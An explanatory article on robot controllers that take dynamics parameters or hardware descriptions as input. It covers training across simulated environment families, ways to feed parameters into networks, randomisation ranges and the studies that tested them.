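# Environment-conditioned policies: controllers that take dynamics parameters as input, and the assumptions behind them

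## What is an environment-conditioned policy?

An environment-conditioned policy is a controller, usually a neural network, that picks a robot's next action from the current state of the robot and its surroundings and a short list of numbers describing the physical system. These numbers might include the mass of an object, the friction of a floor, the strength of a motor or the length of an arm. Engineers train these controllers in simulation, where they can set the numbers to any value, and then run them on hardware, where they usually have to estimate the numbers. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of the idea that researchers build on or dispute in much later work. Its "universal policy" takes the dynamics parameters as input, and a second network estimates those parameters while the policy runs.

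### Learning to act in a simulator

A robot controller runs in a loop. At each step, it reads the state s, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and of the box the robot is pushing. It outputs an action a, such as a force or a target joint angle, and the world then moves to a new state. The designer defines a reward, a number that scores each step. In a pushing task, the reward might rise as the box nears its target. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning methods improve the policy by trial and error. The policy acts, and the learning algorithm records the rewards and adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish.

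Formally, this set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a transition function. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) represents the physics by giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s.

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, which are slow and sometimes dangerous on a real robot. So engineers mostly train in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from equations of motion and can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a four-legged robot whose policy for walking on flat ground took under four minutes to train and then worked on hardware.

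The equations are an approximation, though. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. The sim-to-real gap, when it means performance lost in moving to hardware, is the performance gap. One gap can be large while the other is small. A policy that tolerates wrong physics can transfer well from a crude simulator, while a policy that scores highly by exploiting an error in a very good simulator may fail at once on the robot.

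The problem appears even without hardware. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that much of the field had been testing policies in the same environment they were trained in, and that these policies did badly when the environment changed slightly. Often a new random seed for the starting conditions was enough to make them fail.

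### A block on a table

Suppose a robot pushes a block that is already sliding across a table. The block has mass m, the robot pushes with force F, and the friction coefficient μ sets how strongly the table resists. The block accelerates at

F/m − μg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, roughly 10 m/s². The task is to make the block speed up at 2 m/s². If m = 2 kg and μ = 0.3, friction takes away 3 m/s², so the push has to supply 5 m/s², and the right force is F = m(2 + μg) = 10 N.

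A policy trained only on that block should learn to push with 10 N. The mass and friction never change during training, so a policy that always pushes with 10 N does as well as one that calculates the force from them. On a 4 kg block, the same 10 N gives 10/4 − 3 = −0.5 m/s², so the block slows down. The heavier block needs 20 N, which would accelerate the lighter one at 7 m/s².

The two blocks can have the same position and speed at the moment of the push. A policy that receives only position and speed must then respond to both in the same way, so it cannot be right for both. More training will not help, because the input does not contain the information that distinguishes the blocks. A camera would not reliably supply it either. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

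The block is an easy case because the right force changes smoothly with the mass. But Yu and colleagues found that in many dynamic tasks, a small change in a parameter requires a drastically different way of controlling the robot.

### The family of environments

Write ξ for the vector of dynamics parameters, the numbers that fix how a system responds to actions. For the block, ξ = (m, μ). A parameterised family is then the set of Markov decision processes that share their states, actions and reward and differ only in the transition function, with one member for each value of ξ:

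M(ξ) = (S, A, R, T(s′ | s, a, ξ)).

The environments in a family share the same equations and simulator and differ only in the values of their parameters, ξ. For example, *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of environments in which a robot arm pushes a box. Here ξ has four entries: the mass of the box (0.1 to 1 kg), the friction between box and tool (0.1 to 0.5), the friction between box and table (0.2 to 0.8), and the position of the centre of mass (up to 4 cm either side of the middle).

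Two formal versions of this idea recur in the literature. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the examples of an agent that swings bats of different weights or drives unfamiliar cars. Every task in the family has the same reward function, but the transition function depends on a hidden parameter vector drawn at the start of each task. The paper explicitly assumes that a bounded number of parameters would, if known, fully specify the dynamics, and that their values stay fixed for the length of the task.

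*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) started from a different problem, adapting a website to visitors of unknown age and gender. Its context c selects a whole decision process, so the reward and the starting states can vary along with the transitions. The parameterised family above is the special case in which only the transitions vary, so it is much closer to the hidden-parameter version.

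The context ξ can be treated as part of the state or kept separate. Hallak and colleagues think it better to keep it separate, because it never changes during an episode, so adding it would only split the state space into parts with no path between them. Kirk and colleagues include it in the state, which makes it easier to see how the problem depends on what the policy observes. If the policy receives the context and can observe everything else, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the context is hidden, the problem is partially observable, because the next state depends on something missing from the visible state.

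Terminology varies between papers. Researchers in contextual reinforcement learning call ξ the "context" and a conditioned policy a "context-aware policy". "Universal policy" is more confusing because Yu and colleagues use it for a policy that takes ξ as input, while Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, use it for a policy that takes a goal. In the block task, the target of 2 m/s² is a goal, which changes what counts as success, whereas m and μ are dynamics parameters, which change the effect of a push.

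### Four policies for the same family

Take the two blocks, let each turn up half the time, and keep the friction at 0.3. Four kinds of policy behave as follows.

| Policy | Input | 2 kg block | 4 kg block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 2 kg block only | s | 10 N, speeds up at 2 m/s² | 10 N, slows at 0.5 m/s² |
| Robust | s | 12 N, speeds up at 3 m/s² | 12 N, holds its speed |
| History-based | s, recent states and actions | 12 N, then 10 N | 12 N, then 20 N |
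| Conditioned | s, ξ | 10 N, speeds up at 2 m/s² | 20 N, speeds up at 2 m/s² |

The robust policy comes from domain randomisation, which trains it in simulation with a fresh ξ in each episode while giving it only the state as input. Its 12 N is the single force with the smallest average squared error over the two blocks. Minimising the worst-case error instead would give about 13.3 N, which misses the target by 1.7 m/s² on both. Either force is a compromise that is right for neither block. He and Xu describe the trade as gaining robustness at the risk of conservatism. The compromise is useful when failure has serious consequences and nobody knows which block the policy will face.

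A history-based policy also does not receive ξ, but it receives the last several states and actions, or has a memory that summarises them. Suppose it pushes the block once with 12 N. If the block accelerates at 3 m/s², its mass must be 12/(3 + 3) = 2 kg; if its speed stays constant, the mass is 12/(0 + 3) = 4 kg. The network doesn't have to estimate the mass explicitly, only to push harder after a sluggish response. It performs worse in its first few moves, before it has seen how the block responds, and Hallak and colleagues noted that some loss is unavoidable in every new episode until the context becomes clear.

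History-based policies have a long record on real robots. Peng and colleagues trained a policy with recurrent memory on a simulated arm, randomising 95 quantities, and the policy then pushed a puck to its target on the real arm with no further training. He and Xu cite a later example, a 2024 controller that reads a history of observations and actions and walked a humanoid robot outdoors without any change to its weights.

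The conditioned policy π(a | s, ξ) has to represent a function, here F = m(2 + μg), while the other policies need only a single number or a reaction. Once it has learned that function, it applies the right force from the first push, for these two blocks and for any others in the range where the network learned the function well. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* describes the goal as acting optimally in every environment and "not just in the average case".

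 That 2026 article also says that the field still lacks principled ways of designing networks around the context.

An environment-conditioned policy needs a source for the value of ξ. Kirk and colleagues doubted that conditioning would be much use in sim-to-real work because the context is available in simulation during training but not in the real world afterwards. One solution is to measure ξ directly, for example by weighing the block. More commonly, researchers estimate it from recent motion. This makes the conditioned policy similar to a history-based one, except that it first turns the history into estimates of named quantities. In simulation, researchers can give the policy the true ξ. Such an oracle policy shows roughly how much knowing ξ can help, and Yu and colleagues call theirs an "informal upper bound".

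How much a policy gains from taking the context as input varies a good deal. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contextualize Me* that optimal behaviour across a family of environments requires the context, and the two blocks are an example. But the state sometimes reveals the context. Suppose every episode starts with the block moving at 1 m/s and the policy pushes with 12 N. A second later the light block is moving at 4 m/s and the heavy one still at 1 m/s, so any speed above 1 m/s means the block is light, and even a memoryless policy can push less hard.

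*When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing the hidden parameter would improve the best possible prediction of the next state, given the current state and action. In a small grid world with a hidden wind, the gain was 0.87 nats (a unit of information) when all interior positions and all winds were weighted equally. Over the moves made by a randomly acting agent, it was 0.08, partly because the agent had already drifted downwind, so its position gave evidence about the wind. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps raised the gain to 0.72.

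In a second grid world, where actions failed at a hidden rate, the figure was only 0.06 even with equal weighting, because the dynamics barely differed. Smirnov and colleagues trained no policies, so these numbers concern prediction and don't directly measure reward. They are still a good reason to ask whether ξ could have mattered in any experiment where it seems not to.

### Five assumptions

The example assumes that the pair (m, μ) describes the block perfectly. Yu and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their chosen parameters might not represent real-world dynamics well. They argued that the estimate of ξ can change at every time step, which lets a short list of parameters imitate a richer model, though they had not yet run the method on a robot. Peng and colleagues cited the same concern as a reason to prefer memory over named parameters. In *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*,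 Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019) criticized the approach for its structural assumption that "only a known set of parameters matter". They also objected that estimating the parameters from a few observations is extremely hard and that training requires access to their true values.

Spelled out, a conditioned policy with named parameters relies on five things.

1. The listed parameters are the only ones that matter. Real friction varies with sliding speed, for instance, and then no fixed pair (m, μ) predicts the block's motion at every speed. Structural misspecification is the name for this case, in which no value of ξ makes the equations match the real system.

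2. The real values lie inside the trained range. Training on blocks of 1 to 5 kg does nothing to correct the network's output at 9 kg.

3. The values are constant or change slowly. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris hold them fixed for a whole task. Benjamins and colleagues also allow slow drift, such as joint friction that rises as a badly maintained robot wears. A wet patch halfway across the table fits neither description.

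4. The values can be recovered from motion. Different values of ξ have to produce observably different motion under the actions the robot really takes, a property called identifiability.

5. The true values are available during training. A simulator needs them in order to run, so there they cost nothing. Logs from real robots rarely include them.

Removing ξ from the input does not remove all five assumptions. Peng and colleagues' history-based policy needed no named parameters on the real arm, but it was trained entirely in one simulator, with one set of equations and chosen ranges for 95 quantities. If the real arm behaves unlike every simulated version, this policy, like one that takes ξ as input, has no relevant training to draw on. It does avoid the need to name the right quantities and estimate them one by one, which saves considerable work when the list is long.

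## How is one policy trained across a family of simulated environments?

Training a conditioned policy takes only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. The training program draws a value of ξ, sets the simulator to it, and includes it in the policy's input. Over many draws, the policy trains across the parameterised family and learns how the right action depends on ξ. Estimating ξ on a real robot is a separate step.

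### The universal-policy algorithm

In 2017 Yu and colleagues trained their universal policy like this:

1. Start with a network π(a | s, ξ) that has random weights, and choose a distribution over ξ. They used uniform distributions, so that, for example, every friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0 was equally likely.
2. Draw a value of ξ and a starting state.
3. Run the policy. At each step the network receives s and ξ and outputs an action. The simulator, set to the same ξ, computes the next state and the reward. Store the step.
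4. When the episode ends, draw a new ξ and a new starting state and continue, until the store holds a fixed number of steps (50,000 to 150,000, depending on the task).
5. Update the weights using the stored steps, empty the store, and return to step 2. They made 500 updates.

Trust Region Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method, updates the policy. It uses the stored steps to estimate which way to move the weights to raise the expected reward, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. The update needs no special treatment of the dynamics parameters ξ, because they only add a few numbers to the state. For the block on the table, the input grows from (position, speed) to (position, speed, m, μ).

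Training therefore maximises

E_{ξ∼ρ} [ J(π; ξ) ],

where ρ is the chosen distribution and J(π; ξ) is the expected total reward when the simulator runs with ξ. Domain randomisation for a robust policy has the same objective. The two kinds of training differ only in whether the network receives ξ.

Yu and colleagues had to change only exploration. A learning policy normally reaches new states by acting, so some randomness in its pushes is enough to explore the block's possible positions and speeds. But no push changes the block's mass. A policy that starts an episode with a 2 kg block ends it with a 2 kg block, and it trains on a 4 kg block only if the training program supplies one. The values of ξ the policy experiences therefore depend only on the distribution the designer chose.

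The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, but training on the double-pendulum task took 75 million simulated steps (500 updates of 150,000 steps each).

### Why not train separate policies and merge them?

Yu and colleagues first trained separate policies for different values of ξ and fitted one regression model to them, but it generalised poorly. Interpolating between the separate policies assumes that neighbouring values of ξ call for similar actions. Where a small change in ξ requires a very different policy, the fitted model produces a blend that suits neither value.

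Separate training runs may add to the problem. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot many times with different random seeds and settings. Most runs produced a gallop, but a few produced a trot, a pace or some gait uncommon in animals. Two policies trained separately for nearly identical robots could easily end up with different gaits, such as a gallop and a trot, and a leg position halfway between the two would not fit either gait.

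Training a single network on reward avoids the blending because the network does not copy actions. If a compromise between two gaits makes the robot fall, the reward drops and the next update moves the policy away from that compromise. Yu and colleagues found that a policy trained this way could perform comparably to policies trained for one specific ξ. The network still has to represent a function that may change sharply with ξ, and some ways of feeding in ξ make this easier than others.

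### Ways to feed ξ into the network

The simplest way to give the policy the dynamics parameters ξ is to concatenate them with the state, as Yu and colleagues did. Each unit in the first layer then computes a weighted sum of all these inputs before applying a nonlinear function. The parameters therefore only add a term to each unit's sum, and any multiplication between ξ and the state has to come from later layers.

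Multiplication matters even for the block. Let the target acceleration a* vary and enter as an input. The right force is then

F = m·a* + mμg,

which multiplies a parameter by an input. A network that receives m and a* side by side can approximate the product, but it needs several units to do so, and the approximation is only reliable in the range it trained on.

A second option is to pass ξ through a small encoder network before combining it with the state. In *MANGA*, Bharadhwaj, Yamaguchi and Maeda (2019) encoded the observation and the parameters separately, then joined the two codes. They argued that this keeps the two on a similar scale and suits the difference between observations, which change at every step, and parameters, which stay fixed for an episode. The encoder here receives the true ξ, whereas other methods estimate the encoder's output from recent motion.

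Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, goes further and lets ξ act inside the network. An encoder f turns ξ into a code z, and for each hidden layer j a further small network g_j turns z into two lists of numbers:

z = f(ξ),  (γ_j, β_j) = g_j(z),  h_j ← γ_j ⊙ h_j + β_j.

Here h_j holds the outputs of layer j, one number per unit, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so each unit gets its own scale γ and shift β. In the block task, a unit whose output is a* gives exactly the right force if γ = m and β = mμg. The scale is the important part, because the shift-only variant in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) is roughly equivalent to concatenating the code to the input of every hidden layer.

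FiLM is related to the hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, but it has far fewer parameters to train. HypeRL, a method covered in *HypEMBER* (2026), uses hypernetworks to generate the weights of the policy and of its critics, the networks that predict future reward during training. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) reports that generating every weight of a small controller takes about 434,000 trainable parameters, compared with fewer than 35,000 for FiLM or for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which ξ controls a small correction to each weight matrix.

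### What the recent comparisons found

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 trained policies with the parameters known, and compared concatenation with some form of modulation.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, taught a small simulated humanoid to walk while randomising quantities such as friction, damping and body mass. Marquis and Farhood simulated a small aircraft whose rudder or ailerons could jam, and gave the policy six numbers that encoded which surface had jammed and at what angle. They trained the policy only on surfaces that stayed at one angle after jamming, but also tested it on "flutter", in which the jammed surface jumped to a new angle every 0.2 to 1 second. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, built a set of simulated tasks, in some of which the hidden parameter reverses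 the effect of every motor command. In their modulated policy, a hypernetwork generates the weights of a small block of layers called an adapter.

| Study and measure | Concatenation | Modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, walking, average return (higher is better) | 210 | 316 (FiLM) |
| Marquis and Farhood, jammed rudder, mean path error | 4.3 m | 2.6 m (FiLM) |
| Marquis and Farhood, fluttering rudder, mean path error | 30.5 m | 7.7 m (FiLM) |
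| Benad and colleagues, all tasks, score scaled by task (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.76 (adapter) |

Modulation performed better in every row, though by very different margins. Marquis and Farhood attribute their gap to gradient interference, in which experience gathered under different dynamics pushes the shared weights in opposing directions. In their account, modulation lets the network respond differently to different dynamics without this conflict. Benad and colleagues proved that a network with generated weights can exactly represent some functions that a concatenating network with a common type of unit cannot. But the advantage they measured was small, and it was about the same on tasks that reversed or rearranged the controls as on tasks that varied only ordinary quantities such as gravity.

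The large margins also depend on tuning. Marquis and Farhood tested the best policy they obtained for each architecture. Their FiLM policy did well only when the critic was modulated too. With an ordinary critic, its error on a jammed rudder was 5.3 m, worse than concatenation. With LoRA, modulating the critic made errors much worse, and one intermediate setting of the correction's size produced peak errors above 150 m under flutter, while the settings on either side stayed near 20 m. Hu and colleagues found that FiLM was also sensitive to the learning rate of its layers. Too low a rate left a policy that made almost no use of ξ, and too high a rate made training unstable. FiLM kept its lead, with a return of about 305 against 207, when they replaced the code computed from the true parameters with one fixed code optimised across all the simulated environments. But when a second network had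 to estimate the code from recent motion, the FiLM policy's return fell to about 10, while the concatenating policy's barely changed.

*Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* compares four variants of a network that predicts motion rather than chooses actions. FiLM generalised best beyond the training range, although it added the most trainable parameters. Overall, modulation looks like the better choice when ξ changes the dynamics a lot and there is time to tune it, while concatenation remains a sensible first attempt.

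Whichever design an engineer picks, it's worth checking that the trained policy uses ξ. Hu and colleagues replaced the code with zeros and found that performance barely fell at the lowest learning rate. In a similar earlier test, Yu and colleagues gave their hopping robot's policy a friction value of 0.9 on a track where part of the floor had a different friction. It performed worse than the same policy given the correct value.

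### Choosing the randomisation distribution

The policy is trained only on values of ξ drawn from the distribution ρ, so the choice of ρ matters as much as the network. Researchers usually start with a uniform distribution over a range for each parameter. Before training, Tan and colleagues took their robot apart and measured and weighed the pieces, so they could use narrow ranges for the parameters they had measured and wider ones for those they had to guess.

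| Parameter | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% of measured value | They had weighed the parts |
| Inertia | 50–150% of estimate | They had estimated it by assuming uniform density |
| Motor strength | 80–120% | Motors wear |
| Battery voltage | 14.0–16.8 V | It depends on the charge |
| Delay between sensing and acting | 0–40 ms | They measured 15–19 ms, but it fluctuates |
| Foot friction | 0.5–1.25 | Typical for rubber feet on carpet |

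A uniform distribution is awkward for parameters that are scaled by a factor. Hu and colleagues randomised friction and damping over a range of 0.5 to 2.0. If those numbers multiply a default value, a uniform draw exceeds the default two times in three, because the interval from 1 to 2 is twice as long as that from 0.5 to 1. A log-uniform distribution, which is uniform in the logarithm of the parameter, would make draws above and below the default equally likely. It is the more natural choice when the range spans a factor of ten or more.

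Some studies use a fixed grid of parameter values. Murooka, Hamaya and colleagues (2020), in *EXI-Net*, simulated pushes at evenly spaced values of mass, friction and centre of mass, with four values each for mass and friction. Grids quickly become too large to simulate as parameters are added. Tan and colleagues randomised ten parameters, and a grid with four values of each would have more than a million combinations. Random sampling avoids simulating every combination but leaves many regions of the parameter space thinly covered.

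Gao and colleagues advise redrawing each parameter as often as it changes in reality: an object's mass once per episode, sensor noise at every reading, and motor response as a slow drift. They also recommend preserving real correlations between parameters, such as the one between a surface's friction and its appearance, which both depend on the material. They warn that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

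A designer can widen the ranges as the policy improves instead of fixing them in advance. Automatic domain randomisation starts training with narrow ranges and extends a parameter's range whenever the policy reaches a set level of performance within it. This makes the randomisation a curriculum, a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand succeeded in six of ten trials on cubes that needed 15 face rotations, and in two of ten on the hardest cubes, which need 26. Gao and colleagues point out that this also took a cube fitted with sensors, a conventional program to choose the rotations, and months of large-scale training.

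The other alternative is to fit the distribution to data from the real robot. Given recorded trajectories D, Bayes' rule gives

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) p(ξ),

where the prior p(ξ) can come from datasheets and physical limits, and p(D | ξ) measures how well the simulator with parameters ξ reproduces the recordings. The result is a distribution concentrated on plausible values, and its spread shows how much the data leave open. SimOpt, a 2019 method that Gao and colleagues describe, does something similar in a loop. It adjusts the distribution until simulated runs of the current policy resemble real ones, retrains the policy on the adjusted distribution, and repeats. The resulting policies opened real drawers and put a swinging peg into a hole. The weakness is that the data cover only what that policy did, so the fitted simulator can still be wrong for motions a later policy will try.

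### Why a wide range makes a robust policy cautious

The ranges need care because widening them makes a robust policy perform worse. In the earlier block example, with the same friction and target, the right force is 5 N per kilogram. We assume the robust policy picks the single force that makes its worst miss as small as possible.

| Masses in training | Robust force | Worst miss | Conditioned force |
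|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–3.5 kg | 14.6 N | 0.8 m/s² | 12.5–17.5 N, as needed |
| 2–4 kg | 13.3 N | 1.7 m/s² | 10–20 N, as needed |
| 1–5 kg | 8.3 N | 3.3 m/s² | 5–25 N, as needed |

The average mass is 3 kg in every row, but the robust push gets weaker as the range widens, because a force that suits a heavy block accelerates a very light one far too much. With the widest range, the push is so weak that a 5 kg block slows down.

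In general, with the maximum taken over policies that do not receive ξ,

max_π E_ξ [ J(π; ξ) ] ≤ E_ξ [ max_π J(π; ξ) ].

The left side is the best average score from using the same policy at every ξ, and the right side is the average score from using the best policy for each ξ. A conditioned policy can in principle reach the right side, since it can be a different policy at each ξ. When one policy is optimal at every ξ, the two sides are equal and conditioning on ξ does not improve the score.

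Tan and colleagues measured this loss of performance in simulation. A controller trained with randomisation performed about equally well across inertias from 50% to 150% of the default. One trained without it peaked higher, but its performance could drop sharply away from the inertia it had trained on. Over all their test environments, randomisation lowered both the average return and its spread. They concluded that engineers should randomise only when necessary, although randomisation also narrowed the gap between simulation and their real robot.

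Benad and colleagues found that the benefit of giving a policy the true parameters depends heavily on the task. On tasks where one policy can serve every context, plain domain randomisation scored 0.71, the same as concatenating the true parameters to the policy's input. On tasks where different contexts call for incompatible actions, domain randomisation scored 0.41 and concatenation scored 0.74.

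Conditioned policies also perform worse as the range of dynamics parameters widens. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained policies for simulated walking and hopping bodies with parameters varying by 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and every method earned less reward as the range grew. Their conditioned policy lost the least, but we can't attribute that entirely to the parameter input, because the policy also had extra training objectives and every method got 100 episodes of further practice in the test environment.

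### The pendulum and the hopper

Yu and colleagues' 2017 experiments show both the gain from conditioning and a limit to it. In the first, a cart had to balance two half-metre poles, one on top of the other. The hidden parameter shifted the lower pole's centre of mass sideways by up to 0.6 m in either direction, and also slightly up or down to break the symmetry. The researchers chose this range so that different values would require different balancing strategies. A pole that is heavy on one side has to lean toward the other to balance.

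The paper compares the universal policy with a "regular" controller trained on the same range of pendulums but without the parameter as input. The comparison used 20 trials at each value of the offset, starting from randomly disturbed positions. The universal policy performed better across the range. This is fair evidence that the extra input can help, but it comes from a single simulated task designed so that the input should help. The paper shows the results as curves and gives no overall figure for the gain.

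The hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward as fast as it can without falling, was harder. The policy trained with the friction between foot and floor drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 1.0. Even with the true friction as input, it performed well only from about 0.6 upwards, so it fell short on more than 40% of its training range. Yu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the task and argued that 0.6 to 1.0, roughly wood on concrete to rubber on concrete, covers most practical uses.

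The policy may do worse on slippery floors for at least two reasons. First, a foot slips once the sideways part of its push exceeds μ times the downward part, so the leg can push at no more than about 17° from vertical at μ = 0.3, compared with 31° at μ = 0.6. Perhaps no policy hops well at such low friction. Second, the policy may get too little practice on slippery floors, because the training algorithm collects data by counting steps and draws a new ξ whenever an episode ends. If the hopper falls after 50 steps on slippery floors and lasts 1,000 on grippy ones, then with equal numbers of episodes of each kind, slippery floors supply only about 5% of the training data.

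Comparing the universal policy with one trained only at a friction of 0.4 would help distinguish these explanations. If the specialist hopped well, the fault would lie in the shared training, and a curriculum that gradually widened the range might fix it. Yu and colleagues reported no such test for the hopper, but their result does show that a policy can work over a much narrower range than the one listed in a paper's training table.

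## How can a robot's body be given to a policy as input?

The parameters so far, such as mass and friction, change how a robot moves but not which joints it has. Another robot may have longer links or an extra joint. Members of a parameterised family must share their states and actions, but a seven-joint arm has more angles to measure and more motors to command than a five-joint one, so the two can't belong to the same family. Chen, Murali and Gupta (2018) proposed two ways to handle this in *Hardware Conditioned Policies for Multi-Robot Transfer Learning*. One encodes the robot's geometry in a fixed-length vector. The other learns a separate vector for each robot during training.

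### Writing the geometry into a vector

Manufacturers and labs usually describe a robot's links and joints in a file in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). From this information, Chen and colleagues computed where each joint sits relative to the one before it. Each joint has its own coordinate frame, with the z-axis along the axis of rotation, and six numbers relate it to the next frame:

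P_i = (d_x, d_y, d_z, θ_x, θ_y, θ_z).

The three d values are the offset to the next joint, and the three θ values are the rotation between the frames. The hardware vector chains these from the base to the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm:

v = (P_{−1}, P_0, …, P_{n−1}).

P_{−1} links the base to the first joint, and P_{n−1} links the last joint to the end effector. An arm with n joints therefore has n + 1 blocks of six numbers, or 48 numbers for seven joints. A five-joint arm fills only 36 of these, and the rest are zeros. The state, a list of joint angles and speeds, is also padded with zeros. The policy always outputs seven torques, and the simulator uses the first n.

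The policy needs this information because joint angles alone do not determine the position of the hand. With the elbow bent at a right angle, an arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.3 m has its hand 0.5 m from the shoulder. If the links are twice as long, the same angle puts the hand 1 m away. A list of link lengths would be enough if the arms differed only in those lengths. Chen and colleagues encoded the whole chain because their arms also differed in how the joints were arranged, and because an arm working among obstacles has to keep all its links clear of them.

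The vector contains no masses, friction or damping. Training varied these at random without passing them to the policy, so the policy is conditioned on geometry and robust to changes in dynamics.

### Tests on arms held out of training

Chen and colleagues built nine types of simulated arm from the Sawyer, a commercial robot arm with seven joints, by removing joints. Four types had five joints, four had six, and one had all seven. Each type came in 140 variants with different link lengths and dynamics. In each experiment, they trained a policy on eight types and tested it on 1,000 new arms of the ninth.

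In the reaching task, the hand had to come within 2 cm of a random target. On one held-out six-joint type, the policy with the hardware vector succeeded 92.5% of the time, and the same algorithm without it succeeded 0.2% of the time. This gap is limited evidence about transfer, because the policy without the vector never learned the task. It succeeded at most 2.5% of the time on any of the eight types it had trained on. The result shows that a single torque-controlling policy could not learn to drive such different arms without knowing their geometry.

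A more informative comparison is between a type's score when held out and its score when included in the training set. The second task, pushing a peg into a hole at a random position, allows this comparison for three types.

| Arm type | Success when held out | Success when included in training |
|---|---|---|
| E, six joints | 76.1% | 69.7–79.3% |
| H, six joints | 4.1% | 59.9–66.3% |
| I, seven joints | 23.5% | 62.5–68.5% |

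No type could get near 100%, because some holes were out of some arms' reach. The policy transferred to type E without loss but lost most of its success on H and I. No training arm had used the last six numbers of the vector or the seventh torque, so the policy had no practice with I's seventh joint. It still succeeded 65.6% of the time on I when the hole stayed in one place. When it failed with randomly placed holes, the peg usually still ended up close to the hole. Further training on the new type was much faster than training from scratch.

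Training on a type did not guarantee success either. Type D, a five-joint arm, succeeded only 6.7% of the time in one experiment that included it in training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its two missing joints, but D reached 54.1% in another experiment with a different mix of training arms, so its geometry can't be the whole explanation.

They also ran the reaching policy on a real Sawyer, where it reached 75% of 20 random targets. The policy without the vector did not get the hand close. The training set included simulated seven-joint arms based on the Sawyer, so this tested transfer from simulation to hardware, not to an unfamiliar arrangement of joints. They attribute the robot's jerky motion to a reward that depended only on whether the hand had reached the target.

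### Learning a vector for each robot

On seven-joint arms that differed only in dynamics, a policy given no description of the arm succeeded nearly every time. Adding the true dynamics parameters to its input slowed learning, and so did adding random numbers. This fits the finding by Benad and colleagues that true parameters don't help when one policy can work in every context.

A hopping robot is different, because it is unstable and keeps striking the ground. Its designer usually knows the lengths of its links, but the friction and damping in its joints are hard to measure and change over time. For this case Chen and colleagues replaced the geometry with a latent code, a learned vector z_i for each training robot i. The code starts out random. The training program adds it to the state whenever it simulates robot i, and the gradient step that updates the network's weights also updates the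 code:

z_i ← z_i − η ∂L/∂z_i,

where L is the training loss and η the learning rate. Nobody has to measure anything, because the code settles on whatever helps the policy control that robot.

One policy, trained on 1,000 simulated hoppers with different link lengths, masses, friction and damping, received a code of 32 numbers for each hopper. It performed about as well as a policy that received the true geometry and dynamics, and much better than one that received only the geometry. In a separate run where only torso mass varied, hoppers of similar mass ended up with similar codes.

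The drawback is that a new hopper has no code, so Chen and colleagues had to continue training on the new robots to find one. This was faster than training from scratch but still required experience on every new body. They suggested training a second network to predict the code from a short stretch of motion, and later work developed this idea much further.

Later work used learned codes in much larger models. In *X-VLA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model on 290,000 recorded episodes from seven hardware set-ups. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Each data source had its own learned vectors, called soft prompts. Adding the prompts raised the success rate after adaptation to a simulated arm from 64.6% to 73.8%. A new robot still needs a new prompt, which is first fitted with the rest of the network frozen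 and then trained together with it. The prompts encode differences in camera placement and data collection as well as the robot's body. Zheng and colleagues considered describing each set-up in words instead, but thought that writing the descriptions by hand would not scale.

An explicit vector has the advantage here, since it is available for a new robot before the robot has moved.

### When the description is out of date

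An explicit vector is accurate only if the robot description file it comes from is accurate. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the body changes but the description does not in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. Their policy controls the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kg, and receives the mass of the trunk and the limits of every joint. They put a 5 kg load on the robot's back or restricted the joints of one leg, then gave the policy either the standard description or one that a second network estimated from the last 0.4 seconds of motion.

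| Change to the real robot | Standard description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 trials | 7 of 10 |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| One leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A wrong description can make a policy fail on a robot it would otherwise control. Both changes were severe and of kinds the policy had trained on. If a robot changed in a way the listed quantities don't cover, such as a bent leg, the description would have no entry for the second network to correct.

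### Describing the joints one at a time

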